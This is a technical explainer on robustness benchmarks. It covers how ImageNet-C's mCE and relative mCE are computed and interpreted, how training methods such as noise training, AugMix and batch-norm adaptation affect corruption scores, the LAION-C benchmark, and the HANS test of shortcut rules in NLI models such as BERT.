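ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but it misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images on average. The two figures differ because each corruption error is a ratio to AlexNet's error. Multiplying it by AlexNet's error recovers the actual rate, such as 0.57 × 56.5% = 32% for brightness and 0.83 × 92.3% = 77% for impulse noise. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9%, so corruption adds about 37 points, not the 53 points obtained by subtracting the clean error from the mCE. An mCE can exceed 100%, as it does for SqueezeNet, a small network that does slightly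 worse than AlexNet.

### What dividing by AlexNet does

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's to put them on a comparable scale. They note that any baseline would work. AlexNet is convenient because it is old and well known, but the choice of baseline affects how much each corruption counts.

Cutting a model's error by one point lowers its corruption error by 1/0.565, or about 1.8 points, for brightness, but by only 1/0.923, or about 1.1 points, for impulse noise. A one-point improvement on brightness therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. If ResNet-50 were the baseline, the ratio would be about 2.4.

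The usual score for CIFAR-10-C is mean accuracy over all corruption types and severities, with no reference network. This equals 100% minus the mCE computed with a baseline that has 100% error on every corruption. Mean accuracy is easier to interpret than mCE with a reference network, because a score of 70% means that the model classified 70% of the corrupted images correctly, and a one-point gain counts the same for every corruption type and severity.

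Mean accuracy and mCE can rank models differently. Suppose that model A has 10 points less error than model B under brightness changes, B has 12 points less than A under impulse noise, and the two perform alike on the other ImageNet-C corruptions. B then has the higher mean accuracy, by 0.13 points, but A has the better mCE, by about 0.3 points.

### Better on mCE, no better on relative mCE

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100% to 76.7% while relative mCE rose from 100% to 105%. The last three columns in the table below are calculated from the published corruption errors and AlexNet's error rates.

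| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean accuracy under corruption | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21% | 35 | 37% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 117.9% | 18% | 40 | 31% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% | 26% | 43 | 38% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% | 30% | 43 | 41% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% | 33% | 37 | 47% |
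| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 39% | 37 | 51% |

ResNet-50 correctly classifies nearly twice as many corrupted images as AlexNet, but it is also much more accurate on clean images and loses slightly more percentage points of accuracy under corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better clean accuracy explains most of the improvement in mCE and that robustness itself had barely changed.

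That conclusion depends on measuring the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Laugros and colleagues instead divide accuracy under a distortion by clean accuracy. By that measure ResNet-50 is clearly more robust, since it keeps 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet keeps 37%. AlexNet's accuracy also has less room to fall than a better network's, and under impulse noise it is down to about 8%. A model that guesses at random has a relative mCE of zero, far better than any network in the table, even though its mCE is about 129%.

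Relative mCE is also sensitive to corruptions that reduce AlexNet's accuracy only slightly, because it divides by that reduction. SqueezeNet's relative error for JPEG compression is 229%. Without that corruption, its relative mCE would be about 110% instead of 117.9%.

Clean accuracy does not explain all the differences in mCE. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same clean error, but their mCEs are nine points apart. Some later designs improve on both mCE and relative mCE. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, has an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

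### The rule on training

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how models respond to corruptions that were not in their training data. People handle unfamiliar corruptions easily, such as a new Instagram filter. A model trained on fog and motion blur may do well on ImageNet-C without being able to handle unfamiliar corruptions.

The ImageNet-C rules let researchers train on ImageNet and any other dataset, using standard cropping and mirroring as well as other distortions such as uniform noise. The rules discourage training on the test corruptions, and researchers who do so should state it clearly. The 2018 version was stricter and ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. It also offered the extra corruptions for both training and validation, while the 2019 version describes them only as a validation set.

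A researcher can follow the rule and still prepare a model for the noise group by training it on a very similar distortion. Laugros and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on speckle noise and tested it on Gaussian noise, using five broad animal classes from ImageNet. It kept 97% of its clean accuracy, compared with 81% for a network without such training. Researchers therefore need to state exactly which distortions they used in training.

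### What the design controls and what it omits

Every corrupted image in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C has a clean original with the same label. If a model classifies the original correctly but the foggy version incorrectly, the fog caused the error. Researchers can also measure how accuracy falls as the fog gets thicker. CIFAR-10.1 doesn't allow this kind of comparison because its images have no counterparts in the original CIFAR-10 test set.

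The corruptions are controlled, but the average error across them has no clear relation to conditions in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy when corruptions occur with their real-world frequencies. The benchmark has no data on those frequencies and weights each corruption type equally. A ResNet-50 would misclassify 32% of images if brightness changes were the only corruption, and 77% if impulse noise were. Snow counts as much as motion blur in the average, even for a model used with an indoor camera that will never photograph snow.

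The mix of corruptions is also uneven, with noise and blur making up seven of the 15 types. Laugros and colleagues found that training a network on one type of noise protected it against the others, and they found a similar result for blurs. A method that handles noise and blur can therefore improve almost half of the score. Laugros and colleagues also object that the set contains no hidden objects, shifted positions or rotations.

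Apart from the hidden compression, each image has only one corruption, whereas a photograph taken at night from a moving car may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. The benchmarks also reuse photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so they don't test new backgrounds, viewpoints or varieties of an object. Whether the scores still predict accuracy on natural shifts is a question for later experiments.

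The corruptions in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) take the shape of the scene into account. In ImageNet-C, fog covers near and distant objects alike. In the 3D version, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is exp(−βd), where d is its distance and β is the thickness of the fog. If β is 0.1 per metre, 82% of the light from an object 2 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 14% from one 20 metres away. The paper's 20 corruptions also include blur that varies with distance, changes of viewpoint, and objects partly hidden behind others.

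ImageNet photographs have no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with another network. On scenes with known depth, a test model's errors on corruptions made with true and estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79. They matched the strength of each corruption to its ImageNet-C counterpart using a standard measure of image similarity. To check realism, they compared their focus effects with those of Adobe After Effects, a professional video program. A model's errors on the two had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. After Effects images are also synthetic, so this is indirect evidence about real photographs.

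Model rankings on the 3D version of ImageNet-C broadly follow those on the original, though some gaps between training methods shrink or disappear. Hidden objects and new viewpoints require a full 3D model of the scene, which ImageNet lacks, so Kar and colleagues produced those corruptions from 3D scans. They also did not balance the corruption types, and their average reflects the frequency of each corruption in deployment no better than the original's does.

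## Experiments on what raises a corruption score

An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of about 77% on ImageNet-C, and by 2020 several methods could lower that by 12 points or more without changing the network's design. A lower mCE could mean that a network handles corruptions better in general, or just that its training images resembled the corrupted test images. The most useful experiments change one part of the training and compare results on corruptions that resemble the training images with results on those that don't.

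### Training on noise

Training a network on one type of distortion makes it good at that type but may do little for others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 broad classes, such as dog, car and chair. Networks trained on a single type of distortion beat human volunteers on that type. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount and looks much the same to people.

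Training on many distortions at once didn't make networks robust to a noise type left out of training. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on everything except uniform noise and another on everything except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the eight types in their training data but scored only about 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Chance is 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scores above 70%.

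This seems to conflict with Laugros and colleagues' finding that training on one type of noise protects a network against others. Differences in noise strength may explain the disagreement. The noises Laugros and colleagues used reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by at most 21%, while Geirhos and colleagues' salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of an image's pixels.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, also used milder noise and got much better results than Geirhos and colleagues. They continued training an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of the images. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The network's mCE fell from 77% to 64%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

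The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C for several versions of this experiment. The noise column averages Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

| Noise used in training | 3 noise corruptions | 12 other corruptions | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 42.3% | 39.2% |
| Speckle | 54% | 45% | 46.4% |
| Gaussian, one strength (0.5) | 58% | 47.1% | 49.4% |
| Gaussian, ImageNet-C's five strengths | 65% | 45.2% | 49.2% |
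| Learned "adversarial" noise | 65% | 47.7% | 51.1% |

Training on noise also helps with other corruptions, but much less than with noise. When the training used Gaussian noise at one strength, the three noise corruptions accounted for about 61% of the total gain, although they make up a fifth of the benchmark. Among the other corruptions, accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. It didn't change on brightness or contrast, and it fell from 46% to 44% on fog.

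The two Gaussian rows show that an average can hide the effect of training on the test's own noise strengths. Compared with training at a single strength, training at ImageNet-C's five strengths raised accuracy by seven points on noise and lowered it by two on the other corruptions, but overall accuracy differed by only 0.2 points. Training on speckle noise gives a cleaner test because speckle isn't one of the 15 corruptions, and it raised accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions by only about two points.

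For the last row, Rusak and colleagues trained a second network alongside the classifier to generate the noise that caused the classifier to make the most errors, so the noise kept changing as the classifier improved. This noise changed each pixel independently. When the researchers let neighbouring pixels vary together, the noise formed small patches that looked a little like snow, and accuracy on the snow corruption rose from 36% to 39%. Average accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions fell slightly, to 47.0%.

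### AugMix

Another approach is to train on many mild changes that are not in the test. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) started with a standard set of image operations and removed Cutout and those that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. It also used no noise or blur. The remaining operations include rotating an image, shifting it sideways and posterizing it (reducing the number of colour levels).

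AugMix combines these operations as follows:

1. Make three copies of the image and apply one to three random operations to each.
2. Average the three copies, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the result with the original image, again using a random weight.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 140, 60 and 100 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copies average 108. If the original gets a weight of 0.4, the final brightness is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 108 = 104.8. Averaging keeps the image recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can distort it too much.

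The training procedure creates two such mixtures of each image and penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and the mixtures:

loss = L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

Here L is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, p₀ is the prediction for the original, and p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for the mixtures. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

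JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M)]

M is the average of the three predictions, and KL measures how far each one is from that average. The penalty is zero if all three predictions agree.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10-C with a Wide ResNet:

| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| Random operations | 17.0% |
| Random operations and penalty | 14.7% |
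| Random operations and mixing | 13.1% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

Random operations alone produced 9.9 of the 15.7 points of improvement. Mixing added another three to four points, and the penalty added about two. Adding Mixup, which blends two different training images, raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing doesn't always help.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, with improvements on all 15 corruptions, and reduced its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The starting mCE is four points worse than the one Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error, so comparisons within a paper are safer than comparisons between papers. Rusak and colleagues tested the published AugMix network and measured an mCE of 65%, compared with 77% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the gain is about 12 points in both papers.

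AugMix's gains are also more even than those from noise training. Rusak and colleagues measured AugMix's accuracy at 51% on contrast changes and 54% on motion blur, compared with 39% and 43% for their Gaussian-noise network. Since AugMix trained without noise or blur, these results are better evidence of general robustness than a high score on noise after noise training. But excluding the test's named corruptions from training doesn't exclude everything that resembles them. For example, Rusak and colleagues point out that posterized images look similar to heavily JPEG-compressed ones.

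*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) replaced AugMix's random mixing weights with weights chosen to increase the network's loss. Combined with a new normalisation layer, these weights improved on the best earlier results by 3.03 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C but only 0.71 on ImageNet-C. Without the new layer, the improvement over AugMix was fairly small.

### Why gains on noise can cost accuracy in fog

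Any image can be broken into waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes, such as a sky that gets lighter toward the horizon, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet models on images that kept only their high frequencies. Accuracy reached 50%, even though the images looked almost blank to people.

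Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding one wave at a time to test images and recording the error rate. They compared three CIFAR-10 networks: an ordinary one, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one trained on images altered slightly to fool it (adversarial training). The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more at the lowest. With random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the others.

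Corruptions differ in the same way. For an image X and its corrupted version C(X), Yin and colleagues measured how much of the change is in high frequencies:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The share is large for noise and small for fog and contrast changes. Noise training and adversarial training tended to help more with corruptions that had a larger share, and both lowered accuracy on corruptions with a small share.

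This fits Rusak and colleagues' results well. Blur removes fine detail, so it does less harm to a network that has learned to rely less on fine detail. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) gives this explanation for why training on high-frequency changes helps with both noise and blur. Fog and contrast changes alter the broad patterns that such a network depends on more.

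Adversarial training can severely reduce accuracy on some corruptions. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it reduced accuracy on the strongest contrast change in CIFAR-10-C from 85.7% to 55.3%. On ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with an added denoising layer scored 4.6% on fog, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152. Their own noise training lowered the fog score by only two points, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the method.

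Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", random noise with the same strength at each frequency as the fog corruption, and trained a network on it. If frequency were all that mattered, this should have helped with fog. Instead, accuracy fell at every severity:

| Training method | Fog severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
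| Fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The network did become less sensitive to individual low-frequency waves. But fog also lowers an image's contrast, and its clouds have a structure that random noise lacks. A training distortion can therefore match a corruption on one measurement without preparing a network for that corruption.

The same caution applies to *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022), which reports that adding single waves to AugMix's operations made a CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive at all frequencies. The test also added single waves, so its distortion was much like one the network had seen in training.

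### ImageNet-C-bar

If a method's gains come from general robustness, they should carry over to corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie tested this in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They used a network's internal features to measure how similar two image changes are. Their distance between a training augmentation and a test corruption is:

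distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖ over many random samples a of the augmentation

Here f(a) is the feature vector for one sample of the augmentation, and f̄(c) is the average feature vector for the corruption. They used the closest sample rather than the average because a varied method like AugMix may produce images that resemble a given corruption only occasionally, and the network may still learn from those few.

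Networks tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that were closer to their training augmentations. Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar from new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on it than on ImageNet-C. Researchers who followed the rule against training on the ImageNet-C corruptions could still have ended up with methods that suited those corruptions especially well.

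In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) state the finding more strongly, writing that augmentations designed to improve robustness worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. A correlation between similarity and accuracy cannot support a claim that strong. In Rusak and colleagues' experiment, for example, training on Gaussian noise added 11 points on glass blur, which looks nothing like noise.

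### Adapting to the corrupted images

A network's score can also improve with no further training at all. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature z:

normalised z = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

The network learns γ and β during training, and μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation on the training images. On corrupted images, the feature can have a different mean and standard deviation. If fog makes a feature weaker in every image, subtracting the training mean leaves all the values too low, and later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

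Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020), therefore re-estimated these statistics from the corrupted images, which requires no labels. They combined the source statistics (s) from training with the target statistics (t) from n corrupted images:

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

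N sets the weight given to the old statistics from the training images. If a feature has a mean of 2 on the training images and 6 on 48 corrupted images, and N is 16, the new mean is 16/64 × 2 + 48/64 × 6 = 5. Setting N to zero uses only the corrupted images, while a very large N leaves the network almost unchanged. Keeping some weight on the old statistics helps when n, the number of corrupted images, is small, because a few images give only a rough estimate.

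This lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%, a larger reduction than AugMix or Gaussian noise training achieved. It also helped networks that were already robust. The best ResNet-50 of the time, which combined AugMix with another augmentation method, improved from 53.6% to 45.4%.

An unadapted score estimates how well a network handles a corrupted image without seeing others like it, while an adapted score estimates how well it does after receiving a batch of images with the same corruption. The adapted score may be more relevant for a camera in steady fog, and the unadapted score for a website that receives photographs from many different users. Ranking an adapted network above an unadapted one on mCE alone would confuse the benefit of extra information with the quality of the training. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting adapted results alongside unadapted ones.

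ImageNet-C is also a favourable setting for adaptation because its files are sorted by corruption and severity. A batch that mixes fog, noise and blur has average statistics that may fit none of them. A change in class frequencies can also cause errors, since a batch of only dogs shifts the features even when the images are clean. The method doesn't apply directly to networks without batch normalisation, which include most vision transformers.

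### LAION-C and training data from the web

ImageNet-C's rules assume that researchers know what is in their training data. This is much harder to know for LAION, a family of datasets with hundreds of millions to billions of images from the web. Li and colleagues argue that these datasets already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs, so ImageNet-C no longer measures how models trained on them respond to unfamiliar corruptions. A model could score well because it learned to handle corruptions in general or because it saw the ones in the benchmark many times during training.

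The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence. A search of LAION easily found images that resemble ImageNet-C's. Many recent models do almost equally well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C, the paper's new benchmark. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections by the mean and spread of their features, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

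The evidence makes it likely that models saw corrupted images in training, but it doesn't show how much of their scores this explains. Finding some corrupted images doesn't show how common they are, and a benchmark can be hard because its corruptions obscure the object rather than because they are unfamiliar. A more direct test would be to remove the corrupted images from a web-scale dataset, train the same model again and measure the change in its ImageNet-C score.

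For LAION-C, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

| Distortion | What the program does | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with part of another photograph of similar colour | 4 × 4 tiles | 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
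| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short coloured lines | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | Change of 50 | Change of 150 to 255 |

The benchmark uses 273 images from ImageNet's validation set for each of 16 broad classes. Applying six distortions at five levels to each image gives 131,040 test images. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance. This gives the levels a common reference point, which ImageNet-C's severities lack.

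They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The table compares their accuracy with that of selected models. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

| Model or person | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical Lines | Geometric Shapes | Stickers | Luminance Checkerboard |
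|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
| EVA02-L | 66.8% | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
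| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% |

EVA-G had the highest average of any model in Li and colleagues' results table. Its score is strong evidence against the idea that recent models do well only on corruptions they have seen before. People were more robust than networks on nearly every distortion in the 2018 experiments, but Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers.

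That conclusion depends on the choice of distortions. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best person averages 64.0%, slightly ahead of EVA02-L at 63.3% and well ahead of EVA-G at 57.7%. EVA-G's overall lead comes from the other three distortions, where it averages 77.2% and the best person 46.5%. The 55.2% for the "best person" combines the best scores of different people, because each participant completed five blocks of trials on each of only two distortions.

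On two of these distortions, Stickers and Geometric Shapes, the models may not be recognising the object at all. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest, and Geometric Shapes cover similar amounts. Li and colleagues suggest that models identify the class from what remains of the background, which works only if objects appear against the same kinds of background as in training. Some of the models were trained by filling in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may help with covered objects, so these distortions may be less unfamiliar to those models than they look.

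To compare the mistakes that people and models make, Li and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If a person and a model each have 60% accuracy, they should agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean errors on exactly the same images, and the values for people and models were all below about 0.45. A model that is as accurate as a person therefore won't necessarily fail where a person would expect it to.

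Li and colleagues also tested whether the distorted images still contain enough information to classify. They trained a large vision transformer on about 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy at the strongest level of Vertical Lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so other models' low scores there don't mean the task is impossible. At the strongest level of Stickers, the trained model reached only 14.3%.

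Two published tables conflict on the accuracy of the same transformer before this extra training. One gives 64.4% on Geometric Shapes and 24.6% on Stickers, but the accuracies by level in the other average about 12% and 45%. Since Geometric Shapes and Stickers account for much of the models' lead over people, these results need checking. The lead on Luminance Checkerboard doesn't depend on these figures.

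LAION-C mostly supplements ImageNet-C's results rather than contradicting them. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. If there are no ties, this means the benchmarks agree on which model is better in 83% of pairs.

The extra training also shows how quickly LAION-C could stop being useful, because a model trained on these distortions gains tens of points. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on the benchmark except for analysis. But the images and code are public, so later web-scale datasets may accidentally include similar images.

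## Sentence pairs built to defeat shortcuts: HANS

A model can reach high source accuracy with a rule that is wrong but usually gives the right answer. In MNLI, for example, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually follows from it. McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models trained on MNLI depend on rules like this. HANS tests a particular explanation of how a model reaches its answers, whereas ImageNet-C measures how much accuracy falls under a change.

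### Three shortcuts

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using three shortcuts. Each one is a rule for when to answer "entailment":

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the second sentence is... | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the first, in any order | The lawyer was advised by the actor. / The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
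| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the first | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. / Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the first, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. / The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

The constituent shortcut is a special case of the subsequence shortcut, because every complete clause in the first sentence is also an unbroken run of words. The subsequence shortcut is in turn a special case of lexical overlap, because any such run uses only words from the first sentence.

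MNLI gives a model good reason to learn all three. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs that fit each rule:

| Shortcut | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A model may not learn much even from the 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these by keeping the shortcut and learning a single exception for negation. The other 128 are about one in every 3,000 training pairs.

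In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest that the imbalance may have arisen because paid writers saved effort by reusing the first sentence's words when they needed an entailed sentence.

### Thirty templates and two labels

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One of the templates for the subsequence shortcut is:

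The N₁ P the N₂ V. / The N₂ V.

N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb, so a program can produce the pair "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each of the 30 templates produced 1,000 pairs. The lexical overlap pairs exclude subsequences, and the subsequence pairs exclude constituents, so the three parts of the test share no examples.

HANS uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without comparing it with the premise. It also uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the templates need. Otherwise, a model might fail on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" just because it had never seen "believed" followed by a clause.

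McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" because the difference between them was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, which suggests "neutral", but people would usually take it to imply that the actor didn't, which suggests "contradiction".

A model trained on MNLI still gives a probability for each of three labels. McCoy and colleagues took the most probable label and counted neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first could change the result. If a model gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, the first method gives "entailment" and the second gives "non-entailment". The choice made little difference because the models nearly always gave one label more than 50%.

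Since half of the pairs are entailments, overall accuracy is:

overall accuracy = ½ × accuracy on entailment pairs + ½ × accuracy on non-entailment pairs

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, with 100% on the entailment half and 0% on the non-entailment half. A model that picks one of MNLI's three labels at random also scores 50%, but with 33% and 67% on the two halves. Only separate scores for each label can distinguish a model that follows a shortcut from one that guesses when overall accuracy is near 50%.

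### Four models in 2019

McCoy and colleagues tested four models that represent a sentence in different ways. DA (Decomposable Attention) ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical analysis. BERT is a transformer that learned from a large body of text before its training on MNLI. In this table, the last column is the average of the six HANS columns:

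| Model | MNLI | Entailment: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. The few non-entailed pairs that BERT got right came mostly from a few constructions. It was right on about half of the non-entailed clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless", and on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It got none of the pairs that only swap subject and object.

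People find HANS harder than MNLI. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on HANS, while workers from the same population averaged 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The workers were about as accurate on entailment pairs (75%) as on non-entailment pairs (77%), so the shortcuts probably don't explain their mistakes. The workers' averages exclude 105 of the 200 workers, who failed simple control questions.

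The failures could come from the models' designs or from their training data. To test whether the data was responsible, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, made from the same 30 templates as HANS, and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. Decomposable Attention (DA), which ignores word order, reached only 26% on non-entailed overlap pairs, because many of them can't be solved without word order.

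A perfect score after such training may mean only that BERT had learned the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT scored 84% on the omitted pairs with adverbs like "probably", where the sentence with the adverb doesn't entail the one without it. On omitted passive sentences that were entailments, it scored 0%. The added data still contained passives that weren't entailments, so BERT had perhaps learned a new shortcut, that passives are never entailed.

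### One hundred runs of the same model

Each of these BERT results comes from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

The runs were nearly identical on MNLI. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS's non-entailment pairs, they varied enormously:

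| Non-entailment pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| – Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| – Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| – Relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| – Conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| – Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
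| All subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| All constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

Non-entailed overlap pairs make up a sixth of the HANS test, so the 50-point difference between the best and worst runs on these pairs changes overall accuracy by only about eight points.

Across 100 runs, BERT trained on MNLI averaged 19% on swapped subjects and objects, and one run reached 66%. The 0% scored by the single BERT in the first HANS paper therefore doesn't show a fixed limit of BERT trained on MNLI. The failure on passives is much better supported, because no run got more than 4% of them right.

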